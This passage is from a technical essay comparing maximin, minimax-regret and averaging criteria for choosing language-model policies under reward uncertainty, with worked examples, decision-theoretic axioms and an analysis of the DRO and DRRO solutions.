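Moving a reward's zero doesn't change which policy averaging picks, but changing its unit can. After the division, A's gain under reward 1 exactly offsets its loss under reward 2, and every policy ties. The reference criterion is the least sensitive to these changes. Multiplying a reward by a positive number can't turn an improvement into a loss, so the no-harm guarantee still holds after any such rescaling. When several policies improve on the reference, though, the unit can still affect which one the criterion picks.

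Comparisons carry some information about the unit, because a response with a larger lead wins more often. But Zhu and colleagues mention that in practice one may divide all the rewards by a temperature parameter, which they set to 1. A lead of 6 at temperature 1 predicts the same choices as a lead of 12 at temperature 2. The data measure how consistently people choose, which can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, but people may split evenly over two pieces of medical advice even when one is much worse for the patient.

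Large leads are hard to measure. A response with a lead of 6 loses about one comparison in 400, and one with a lead of 8 loses about one in 3,000, so it takes many comparisons to tell them apart. Minimax regret is sensitive to these large leads. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the known guarantees for learning from comparisons alone get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. It proves that this problem goes away if the data also include reasonably accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is. In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of the paper's methods had the highest average win rates against the starting model. The ratings help with the unit of the reward but not with its zero, because they only measure differences between responses.

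Some training algorithms discard both. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half the group are A and half are B, scores of 10 and 4 become $+1$ and $-1$, and scores of 1 and 2 become $-1$ and $+1$. This stabilises training, but it also means that a prompt where the choice hardly matters can push the policy as hard as one where it matters a lot. (Finding a common unit is harder still when the rewards belong to different people.)

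### When the level means something

A defender of worst-case value can accept that comparisons leave the zero open but argue that some rewards have a natural zero, such as those that measure harm. Let 0 mean that the user is as well off as with no answer. Suppose that under reward 1 both responses help, with A at 10 and B at 4, and under reward 2 both do harm, with A at $-2$ and B at $-1$. Maximin gives B, which limits the harm. Minimax regret gives A with probability 6/7, because under it, one point less harm is worth as much as one point more help.

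Defenders of regret can reply, as they did about the storm in Sanabria's example, that the scores should then measure how much each point matters. If harm matters ten times as much as help, the gap under reward 2 becomes 10, and minimax regret gives A with probability $6/16$, or $3/8$. The reply is fair, but the correction requires knowing which scores lie below zero, so a developer who has kept only the differences can't make it.

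Whether the level matters also depends on what the reward is for. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all rewards that fit the feedback equally well and choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. If the purpose is to find a policy, the error is that policy's regret under the true reward, and constants cancel. If the purpose is to judge how good various policies are, the error is the largest mistake about any policy's value, and a wrong constant counts in full. A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release at all has the second purpose, so regret doesn't help.

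An ordinary reward model doesn't help much either, because a single score from it has no meaning as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses such as safety gating need an additional calibration step. Similarly, Viano and colleagues point out that comparison data look the same whether both responses are good or both are bad. The reward's level has to come from another source, such as people who rate each response on its own.

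Such ratings can even improve estimates of the differences. Lee and colleagues compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Taking differences removes any error that affects all of a prompt's ratings equally, such as raters being harsh about one topic. But in linear models it can also make the estimates noisier, so fitting the ratings directly can work better when those shared errors are small.

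A refusal could also set the zero. Suppose that refusing to answer scores 0 under both rewards in the harm example. Comparing a refusal with the other responses then shows how far A and B lie above or below zero. Maximin then always refuses, while minimax regret gives A five times in six and refuses otherwise. But this works only if a refusal is equally good under both rewards. Someone who urgently needs the answer may be much worse off without it, and comparisons can't show whether that is so, because they don't determine the refusal's own score under either reward.

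## Which policies count as the best in hindsight

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change regret, because regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same reward. Regret therefore depends on which policies are available, and adding a policy can raise the regret of the others even if nobody chooses it.

If the two-response example also includes a response C that scores −1 under reward 1 and 12 under reward 2, the best achievable score under reward 2 rises from 2 to 12. The best achievable score under reward 1 is still 10.

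| Response | Score, reward 1 | Score, reward 2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret without C | Worst-case regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| C | −1 | 12 | −1 | – | 11 |

If the policy must always give the same response, minimax regret picks A when C is excluded and B when C is included, even though the scores of A and B stay the same and the developer doesn't use C. Maximin picks B in both cases because a response's worst-case value doesn't depend on the other responses.

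The pairwise choices are stranger. Between A and B, minimax regret picks A. Between B and C it picks C, which has a worst-case regret of 5 against B's 10. So B loses to each of the others in a pair but wins when all three are on offer. (A and C tie.)

If the policy can mix responses and gives B with probability $b$, its regrets under the two rewards add up to $11+5b$. The larger regret is therefore at least 5.5, and it equals 5.5 only if the policy gives A half the time and C half the time. The maximin policy also changes, giving A with probability 13/22 and C with probability 9/22, for a worst-case value of 5.5. Both changes are unsurprising because both policies use the new response.

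But mixing doesn't remove the problem. If we replace C with a response D that scores −10 under reward 1 and 3 under reward 2, the benchmark under reward 2 rises from 2 to 3. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise then has regrets of $6(1-p)$ under reward 1 and $1+p$ under reward 2. The minimax-regret policy never gives D, but D's presence lowers its probability of giving A from 6/7 to 5/7. This matches the previous section's formula $p=(k-2)/7$ with $k=7$ instead of 8, so an unused response can shift the minimax-regret policy just as an arbitrary constant shifts the maximin policy.

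### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's axioms

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He argued that someone who picks an option from a long list should still be willing to pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Minimax regret violates this condition, because it picks B from all three responses but not from A and B alone. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the choice by adding options that will never be chosen.

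The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision criteria by their axioms. He set out each problem as a table with a row for every option and a column for every state of the world. In RLHF the rows are policies and the columns are reward functions. Some of his axioms are hard to reject, such as ranking one policy above another if it does better in every state. Three others conflict once the basic ones are in place:

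| Criterion | Adding an option | Adding a constant to one reward | Listing a reward twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Old ranking stays | Ranking can change | Ranking stays |
| Minimax regret | Old ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking stays |
| Average, equal probabilities | Old ranking stays | Ranking stays | Ranking can change |

Averaging avoids the dispute between the other two rules, but its choice depends on how many times each reward is listed. With equal probabilities on the original two rewards, it picks A. If the developer lists reward 2 seven times, it picks B, so seven near-copies of one reward model in an ensemble could reverse the decision. Someone with real probabilities would divide reward 2's probability among the copies, and the choice would not change. Chernoff's own axioms led him to the equal-probability rule. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and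 decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz published a characterisation before Milnor's paper and credited his axioms to an earlier discussion paper by Chernoff.

The axioms support maximin less firmly than the table suggests. Puppe and Schlag (2006) let each state have its own range of possible payoffs and found that maximin is still the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms if the ranges overlap. But if the payoffs in one state are always lower than in the others, the axioms also permit ignoring that state. In the original example, scores run from 4 to 10 under reward 1 and from 1 to 2 under reward 2, so if no other scores were possible, the axioms would permit ignoring reward 2. The results for minimax regret depend on overlap in a similar way.

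Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a decision criterion should have and notes that no common criterion has them all. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions. Nordbrock gives examples to show that these conditions can't be dropped.

### Why the list of options might matter

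The economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye later gave minimax regret its own axioms, in papers from 2008 and 2011. Both accept that the choice depends on the list of options, which economists call the menu. For Hayashi, this dependence is what regret aversion means, because the person cares about forgone opportunities. Stoye weakens Chernoff's condition so that an added option may change the choice only if it is the best one in some state. C and D both meet this requirement. Adding a response that scores 5 under reward 1 and 1.5 under reward 2 would not change the choice between A and B, because that response isn't the best under either reward.

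In return, minimax regret keeps the full independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to restrict. Suppose an older system that the developer can't change answers half the prompts, and its answers score 0 under reward 1 and 20 under reward 2. If the new policy gives A to the other half, the overall averages are 5 and 10.5. If it gives B, they are 2 and 11. Maximin picks B without the older system but A with it, even though the developer's choice doesn't affect that system. Minimax regret picks A in both cases, since the shared half cancels and every regret is halved. A defender of maximin can answer that the switch is sensible because the older system already protects users if reward 2 is true, so the new policy no longer has to.

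So each criterion depends on something that doesn't affect the other. Chernoff's objection matters more when the set of options is arbitrary. Manski's planner chooses between training and no training, and nobody is likely to add a third option to manipulate the result, but there is no such obvious set of options for a language model.

### Plans that the developer later abandons

The dependence on the menu is harder to accept when the developer chooses in stages. Suppose the developer must pick one response outright, but first discards one of the three and later chooses between the other two. Among all three, minimax regret favours B, so the developer plans to discard C and then give B. But once C is gone, the benchmark under reward 2 falls back to 2, and minimax regret picks A. The developer has abandoned the plan without learning anything new, and gives a response that looked worse than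 B at the start. If the developer had discarded A first, minimax regret would have picked C.

Something similar can happen when a team shortlists several trained models and compares only the finalists, or when it repeats RLHF in rounds and recomputes the benchmark each time. Counting C in the benchmark even after discarding it would keep the plan unchanged. But the developer would then be judging policies by a standard that none of them can still meet, and regret was appealing because it didn't count unavoidable losses against a policy.

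Maximin avoids this reversal because its ranking of A and B never depended on C. But under either criterion, a developer who chooses at random may want to reconsider after seeing the draw. If the maximin mixture draws C, the worst-case value of that draw is −1, and B would look better. If the regret mixture draws A, its worst-case regret is 11, against 10 for B. The developer can't reconsider when a language model does the sampling, because the model sends the answer it samples with no second decision in between.

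Regan and Boutilier met a related difficulty when they computed policies. A maximin problem can often be solved one stage at a time, but doing the same with regret would let the adversary choose a different reward at every stage, which gives it too much power. They therefore optimise the whole plan at once and hold the reward fixed over time. Their bound applies to an agent that follows that plan to the end. An agent that recomputes its regret partway through, counting only what is still possible, may depart from the plan.

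### Which rivals a language model should have to match

A developer who wants to minimise a language model's regret must first decide which rival policies to compare it with. The definition in the first section takes the rival from the same class $\Pi$ as the chosen policy but leaves $\Pi$ unspecified.

The widest choice is to allow every probability distribution over strings of text. The hindsight-best policy then always gives the highest-scoring string. This keeps the mathematics simple, because the developer can treat each prompt separately and the benchmark is the top score. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 fragments each, and the highest-scoring one under some plausible reward may be one that no existing network would write.

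A narrower class contains only the policies that the network can represent. One set of weights has to serve every prompt, so improving one kind of answer may make another worse, and the best policy in this class is subject to the same tradeoff. Nobody can compute the best network for a given reward, so the developer would have to estimate the benchmark by training a separate network for each plausible reward, and training might not find the best one.

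The class can also be a neighbourhood of the reference policy, such as all policies within a certain KL divergence of it, or all policies that at most double its probability of any response. If the class contains only the reference policy, but the developer can still choose a policy outside the class, minimax regret becomes the criterion of guaranteed improvement over the reference.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. The choice of class then has a large effect:

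| Rivals that count | What the policy may do | Benchmarks, rewards 1 and 2 | Minimax-regret policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of A and B | The same | 10 and 2 | A 6/7, B 1/7 | 0.86 |
| Any mix of A, B and C | The same | 10 and 12 | A 1/2, C 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Any mix of A, B and C | Mix A and B only | 10 and 12 | Always B | 10 |
| At most double the reference's probabilities | The same | 9.94 and 2.20 | A 86%, B 12%, C 2% | 0.86 |

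In the third row, the developer counts every string as a possible rival, including C, which the network can't write. C still sets the benchmark under reward 2, and the regret there is so large that the policy gives B every time to reduce it. Critics fault maximin for making the same choice. A developer can avoid this by drawing the rival and the policy from the same class.

Matching the classes doesn't help if the network can write C and C is good only under a far-fetched reward. If C scores $s$ under reward 2, the minimax-regret policy writes C with probability $(s-1)/(s+10)$. Raising $s$ from 12 to 100 raises C's share from 50% to 90%, even though C is still the worst response under reward 1. The same change lowers C's share under maximin from 41% to 8%, because the higher C scores under reward 2, the less of it the policy needs to make up for A's low score there.

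Allowing only policies within a neighbourhood limits how much a response like C can raise the benchmark. If no response may become more than twice as likely as it was, C's probability stays at or below 2%, and even a score of 100 adds at most 2 points. For pairwise preferences, Gupta and colleagues' rule that the opponent may use only responses the data cover has a similar effect.

A KL penalty is a less reliable limit. If the benchmark includes the penalty, a rival that always gives a response with reference probability $\varepsilon$ has a value equal to that response's score minus $\lambda\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For a one-in-a-million response such as C, the deduction is $13.8\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, C's score falls from 12 to −1.8 and C no longer affects the benchmark, but with $\lambda=0.1$ it falls only to 10.6 and C still sets the benchmark under reward 2.

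Narrow classes have a drawback too, because they can hide a large loss of reward. In the last row of the table, the worst-case regret is 0.86, but if reward 2 is true, the policy earns about 1.3 when always giving C would have earned 12. The benchmark leaves out most of that gap because the rival policy also had to stay close to the reference policy.

### When the set of rewards is too wide

Restricting the rivals can't rescue a policy if the ambiguity set contains rewards that flatly contradict each other. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a simple version of this. He measures the share of the attainable value that a policy loses, which he calls proportional regret:

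$$\frac{\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi') - \min_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')}$$

The best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Unlike ordinary regret, this share doesn't depend on the reward's unit.

Suppose that the set contains a reward $r$ and a reversed copy $-mr+b$, with $m>0$, and that policies differ in value under $r$. Reversing the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy that loses a share $q$ of the attainable value under $r$ loses a share $1-q$ under the copy. At least one of these shares is one half or more, so no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half under both rewards.

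The original example meets the condition because reward 2 equals reward 1 multiplied by $-1/6$, plus $8/3$. Giving A half the time, as in the previous section's rescaled version, attains the bound. With many responses, the reversed copy has to reverse every comparison, so the set must be much wider. Turner shows that the set is wide enough if every score can independently take any value between two fixed numbers and the agent has a meaningful choice to make. A set that lets each proxy score be off by up to the same amount meets this requirement once that amount exceeds half the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

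For a language model, the worst-case loss is much higher than one half. A set that wide includes, for each response, a reward that gives the top score to that response and the bottom score to all the others. With $n$ possible responses, any policy gives some response a probability of at most $1/n$, so its worst-case loss is at least $1-1/n$, which is close to 1. The policy that minimises this loss gives every string equal probability, so it writes gibberish. Maximin is no more useful, because in its worst case every response gets the bottom score and all policies tie.

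Turner's theorem assumes that the agent never learns anything about the true reward. He also considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with the best one after $t$ steps. If the agent can always get back to its starting point within $k$ steps, it loses at most a share $1-\gamma^{t+k}$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $t+k=15$, that is 14%. If the agent must instead make an irreversible choice early on, the worst-case loss can be total even with perfect correction afterwards, which is why Turner turns away from worst-case regret. A chatbot's developers are somewhere in between, since they can retrain the model after complaints but can't take back the answers it has already sent.

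### A bound for one menu

A regret bound holds only for the responses used to calculate it. The 6/7 mixture of A and B has a worst-case regret of 0.86 when those are the only responses. If C becomes possible, the same policy's regret under reward 2 is $12-8/7$, or about 10.9, although its worst-case value is still 1.14. Each generation of language models can write answers that the previous one couldn't, so a developer who relies on a regret bound has to recompute it. A guaranteed minimum value remains valid as long as the policy and the ambiguity set stay the same.

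Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, which studies how to allocate donor hearts in the United States. They wanted to learn how much weight people give to six outcomes, including life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. The feasible policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice, so the weights had to remain useful for policies that nobody had yet proposed. Low regret among the current policies doesn't ensure this. If one policy is best on all six outcomes, its regret is zero whatever the weights are, so the developer can choose it without learning anything about them.

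They show that regret can provide the missing guarantee if the rivals include every hypothetical combination of outcomes, achievable or not. Write the true weights as a vector $u$ and the estimate as $\hat u$, both of length 1, and let the possible outcomes be all vectors of length 1 with no negative entries. The best outcome for someone with weights $u$ is $u$ itself, with a value of 1. Choosing $\hat u$ instead gives a regret of

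$$1-\hat u\cdot u \;=\; \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat u-u\rVert^2$$

A worst-case regret of $\varepsilon^2/2$ therefore means the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights, and that accuracy applies to any later set of policies. In simulations, the paper's method reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than an existing method based on minimax regret. In the study, 26 participants answered an average of about 40 comparisons each.

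They then averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on the average. On historical data from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the value that an allocator with perfect foresight of donors and patients could have reached, compared with 66% for the current rules. The impossible outcomes did no harm because they were used only to estimate the weights. Zilberstein and colleagues judged the finished policy against the best allocation of the hearts that were actually available.

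## The policy each criterion selects for a single prompt

Allowing the comparison policy to be any distribution over responses makes the benchmark demanding but the problem solvable. Wang and colleagues use this widest class and work out exactly which policy each criterion selects when the ambiguity set contains every reward within a distance $\delta$ of the proxy. Over that set, maximin is a form of DRO, and they call minimax regret distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO).

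The problem can be solved one prompt at a time under two conditions. The developer must be able to set the response probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other, and the budget $\delta$ must apply to each prompt separately. The adversary then gains nothing by coordinating its changes across prompts, so a policy's worst-case regret is the average of its worst-case regrets on the individual prompts. The developer can minimise that average by minimising each prompt's worst-case regret separately. The same argument works for worst-case value.

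A real language model does not meet the first condition, because the same weights produce all its answers. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each prompt's solution as a target that training approaches as closely as the network allows.

The rest of this section mostly uses one prompt with three responses, whose proxy scores are 3, 2 and 0. The absolute errors in these scores sum to at most 2, which is the $\ell_1$ bound from the first section with $\delta = 2$.

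### Maximin when the total error is limited

Lowering a response's score by one point costs the policy that response's probability. The most damaging use of the budget is therefore to take all of it off the response that the policy gives most often:

$$\min_{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_1\le\delta}\;\sum_i \pi_i r_i \;=\; \sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i \;-\; \delta\,\max_i \pi_i$$

DRO maximises the right-hand side. Always giving the first response earns 3 on the proxy, but the adversary can remove 2, so its worst-case value is 1. If the policy gives the first response with probability $q \ge 1/2$ and the second otherwise, its worst-case value is $(2+q)-2q = 2-q$. This reaches its maximum of 1.5 at $q = 1/2$.

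In general, if no response's probability may exceed some cap, the best policy fills responses to the cap in order of proxy score, highest first. As the cap varies, the worst-case value changes linearly between the points where the cap is $1/k$ for a whole number $k$, so one of those points is optimal. DRO therefore gives the top $k$ responses equal probability, with $k$ chosen to maximize their average proxy score minus $\delta/k$. In the example, that quantity is 1 for $k=1$, 1.5 for $k=2$ and 1 for $k=3$.

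### Minimax regret and the threshold rule

The regret adversary also picks a rival response $i$. Adding the whole budget to that response's score raises the rival's value by $\delta$ and the policy's value by only $\delta\pi_i$, so regret grows by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$. Taking the budget off some other response $j$ would add only $\delta\pi_j$, which is never more. The worst-case regret is therefore

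$$\max_{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_i r_i-\sum_j\pi_j r_j\Big] \;=\; \delta \;+\; \max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)\;-\;\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j$$

Since $\delta$ is fixed, DRRO maximises the policy's proxy value minus the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. Wang and colleagues call $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ the uncovered reward of response $i$. It is large when the response has a high proxy reward and the policy rarely produces it.

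If a policy always gives the first response, the uncovered rewards are $3-2=1$, 2 and 0. The second response has the largest, so it determines the worst-case regret. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ to it lowers its uncovered reward by $2\varepsilon$ and the policy's proxy value by $\varepsilon$, for a net reduction in regret of $\varepsilon$. This also raises the first response's uncovered reward by $2\varepsilon$. The two uncovered rewards are equal when $1+2\varepsilon = 2-2\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 1/4$, and moving more probability would increase regret. DRRO therefore gives the first response with probability $3/4$ and the second with probability $1/4$.

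With more responses, the solution uses a threshold $t$ that no uncovered reward may exceed. Number the responses from the highest proxy score to the lowest. For a given $t$, the cheapest policy is

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta}\quad\text{for } i\ge 2,\qquad \pi_1 = 1-\sum_{i\ge2}\pi_i$$

Each lower-ranked response gets just enough probability to bring its uncovered reward down to $t$, and the top response gets the rest. Wang and colleagues compare this to filling a vessel with water. Lowering $t$ by one point reduces regret by one point, but it also moves probability away from the top response. This lowers proxy value by the sum of $\hat r_1-\hat r_i$ over the responses above the threshold, divided by $\delta$. DRRO therefore lowers $t$ until that sum would exceed $\delta$ or no probability is left to assign. In the example, the probability runs out first, at $t = 1.5$.

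| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (top response only) | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DRRO | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

DRO has more worst-case regret than the greedy policy, which ignores uncertainty in the reward. DRO's regret is highest when the true rewards of the three responses are 5, 2 and 0. The top response is then better than its proxy reward indicates, but DRO gives it only half the time.

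### How the policies change with the budget

For two responses whose proxy scores differ by $g$, both rules always choose the higher-scoring one when $\delta$ is below $g$. When $\delta$ is above $g$, DRO chooses each response half the time, and DRRO chooses the lower-scoring one with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac{g}{2\delta}$. As $\delta$ passes $g$, DRO therefore jumps to an even split, while DRRO moves toward one gradually, as in the running example.

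| Budget $\delta$ | DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.63, 0.38, 0 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.32 |

The jump is awkward because nobody knows $\delta$ precisely. If a developer raises the estimate from 0.9 to 1.1, the DRO policy goes from always giving the first response to giving each of the two responses half the time, while the DRRO policy hardly changes.

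Both rules approach the uniform distribution as $\delta$ grows, which for text means gibberish. How soon this happens depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose a prompt has one good answer that scores 3 and a million others that score 0. DRO always gives the good answer while $\delta$ is below 3. Once $\delta$ passes 3, the good answer's true reward might be lower than the others', so DRO gives every answer equal probability and almost never produces the good one. DRRO gives only the good answer until $\delta$ reaches 3 million, because spreading probability over the million others would lose far more proxy value than it would save in regret.

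(Wang and colleagues say that DRRO gives every response some probability once $\delta$ exceeds the sum of all the responses' leads over the lowest-scoring one. That sum is only 3 here. Their theorem also requires the sum of the top response's leads over the others to be at most $\delta$, and their remark leaves this condition out.)

This is an extreme prompt. When a thousand differently worded answers all score 3, DRO spreads its probability evenly over them until $\delta$ reaches 3,000, and users lose nothing. Spreading probability hurts users most on prompts with few good answers, such as a question with a single correct reply in a required format.

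### When the proxy ranks the responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that the DRRO policy's true reward is at least as high as the DRO policy's whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. The true scores can be any increasing function of the proxy scores, so the result holds even if the gaps between proxy scores are badly wrong.

DRO divides its probability equally among its top $m$ responses. DRRO divides its probability among the top $k$, never giving a lower-ranked response more than a higher-ranked one, and the proof shows that $k$ is at most $m$. For every $j$, DRRO therefore gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability as DRO does. Moving probability only up the ranking is enough to turn DRO's policy into DRRO's, and such moves can't lower the true reward if the ranking is right. For example, if the true scores are 100, 1 and 0, DRRO's true reward is 75.25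 and DRO's is 50.5.

By the same reasoning, though, the greedy policy beats both, because it puts all its probability on the top response and would earn 100. When the ranking is correct, hedging only reduces what a policy earns, and the theorem establishes that DRRO loses less this way than DRO does. That supports the charge that DRO is too cautious when caution isn't needed. But developers use robust methods because the ranking may be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

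Suppose the true scores are 2, 3 and 0, so the proxy has swapped the scores of the two good responses. This reward is in the ambiguity set, because the two errors of 1 add up to 2. The expected reward is 2.5 for DRO, 2.25 for DRRO and 2 for the greedy policy. The table gives each policy's expected reward under several rewards in the set.

| True scores | Greedy | DRRO | DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
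| 3, 2, 0 (the proxy is exact) | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5, 2, 0 | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

DRRO's reward minus DRO's is a quarter of the difference between the first response's true reward and the second's. That difference can be anywhere from −1 to 3, so DRRO can do better than DRO by as much as 0.75 or worse by as much as 0.25. That trade suits someone who minds missed gains, but someone who mainly wants protection when rewards are low may prefer DRO, because it does better in the last row, where even the best response has a reward of only 2.

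### The result depends on how errors are measured

DRO spreads its probability because the adversary can introduce only a limited total error and does the most damage by putting all of it on one response. If $\delta$ instead limits each response's error separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the adversary lowers every score by the same amount, as described earlier. Spreading probability then gives no protection, so DRO is greedy for every $\delta$.

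The DRRO policy still hedges. Wang and colleagues show that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\delta$ gives the same DRRO policy as an $\ell_1$ budget of $2\delta$, because either budget lets the adversary widen the rival's lead over every other response by $2\delta$.

Both norms are special cases of one pair of formulas. If $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_p\le\delta$, the worst-case value and worst-case regret are

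$$\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\delta\,\lVert\pi\rVert_{p^*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i\Big\{\hat r_i-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle+\delta\,\lVert e_i-\pi\rVert_{p^*}\Big\}$$

where $\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle$ is the policy's proxy value, $e_i$ is the policy that always gives response $i$, and $p^*$ satisfies $1/p+1/p^*=1$. For $p=1$, the norm $\lVert\pi\rVert_{p^*}$ is the largest probability. For $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. For $p=\infty$, it is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1 for every policy, so the penalty has no effect on the choice.

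With $\delta=2$ throughout, the running example gives these probabilities for the first response (the second gets the rest):

| Norm on the errors | DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$: total error at most 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $\ell_2$: root of the summed squares at most 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| $\ell_\infty$: each error at most 2 | 1 | 0.63 |

The ambiguity set grows from the top row to the bottom, since every reward in the $\ell_1$ set is also in the other two. As the set grows, the DRRO policy hedges more, while the DRO policy hedges less until the uncertainty no longer affects it. The two policies are almost the same in the middle row.

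The ranking theorem therefore holds for the $\ell_1$ norm but reverses for $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_\infty$, DRO is greedy, so it achieves at least as much reward as DRRO when the proxy ranks responses correctly. Maximin can fairly be called too cautious in the first row, but not in the third.

Wang and colleagues chose the $\ell_1$ norm largely because it is practical. It lets them compute the correction for a sampled response from that response's own probability, whereas any norm strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ would also require the probabilities of all the other responses. It also gives $\delta$ a direct meaning, the total error on a prompt. Neither reason is evidence about the kinds of errors reward models make. A total error of 2 spread over a vast number of possible answers means that nearly every score is almost exactly right. The $\ell_\infty$ set allows every score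 to be off by 2 at once, in the worst possible pattern. A reward model that overrates long answers fits neither description well, since its errors are numerous and all follow one pattern.

### Why a looser bound proves little

Wang and colleagues' other theoretical argument uses the earlier ambiguity set, which allows larger errors on responses the data cover poorly. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the coverage-weighted error applies to all prompts together, so the adversary can concentrate the error on the prompt where it does the most harm. Wang and colleagues also restrict both the developer and the rivals to policies near the reference.

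Write $C(\pi)$ for a policy's largest ratio of probability to coverage, and $C(\pi-\pi')$ for the same ratio with the difference between two policies' probabilities on top. If $\pi^*$ is the best allowed policy under the true reward, the shortfalls from it satisfy

$$\text{DRO shortfall}\;\le\;2\varepsilon\,C(\pi^*), \qquad \text{DRRO shortfall}\;\le\;2\varepsilon\max_{\beta}\,C(\beta-\pi^*)$$

where $\beta$ ranges over the policies that are best under some plausible reward.

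Either DRO's or DRRO's bound can be smaller. Suppose a prompt has two responses that make up 80% and 20% of the data. If the allowed policies give the first response between 75% and 80% of the time, and 80% is truly best, then $C(\pi^*)=1$ and DRO's bound is $2\varepsilon$. The rival policy at 75% differs by 5 percentage points, a quarter of the second response's 20% share of the data, so DRRO's bound is $0.5\varepsilon$. If instead every policy is allowed, always giving the first response is truly best, and always giving the second is best under some plausible reward, then DRO's bound is $2\varepsilon/0.8=2.5\varepsilon$ and DRRO's is $2\varepsilon/0.2=10\varepsilon$.

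Even where DRO's bound is the larger one, it only limits how bad the policy can be, and the actual shortfall may be far smaller. Here it is easy to find a better bound. DRO maximises proxy value minus $\varepsilon C(\pi)$, so the proxy value of $\pi^*$ can exceed that of the DRO policy by at most $\varepsilon[C(\pi^*)-C(\pi_{\text{DRO}})]$. The proxy's error on the difference between the two policies adds at most $\varepsilon C(\pi^*-\pi_{\text{DRO}})$. By the triangle inequality, the total is

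$$\text{DRO shortfall}\;\le\;\varepsilon\big[C(\pi^*)-C(\pi_{\text{DRO}})\big]+\varepsilon\,C(\pi^*-\pi_{\text{DRO}})\;\le\;2\varepsilon\,C(\pi^*-\pi_{\text{DRO}})$$

DRO therefore has a guarantee in terms of differences too. When the allowed policies lie between 75% and 80%, DRO's shortfall is also at most $0.5\varepsilon$, so its apparent disadvantage disappears. Wang and colleagues claim only that DRO's guarantees *can* be looser, which is true of the guarantees they prove. To show that DRO performs worse, they would need a lower bound on its shortfall or an experiment.

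### With a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their objective because they see it as a last resort that limits how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the reward. Standard RLHF includes the penalty, which changes the solution under both criteria.

Write $\pi^*_r$ for the policy that is optimal under reward $r$ once the penalty counts. As the first section described, it multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and divides by the total, $Z_r=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

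$$r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\log Z_r$$

Substitute this into the penalised value of any policy $\pi$, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;=\;\lambda\log Z_r-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_r)$$

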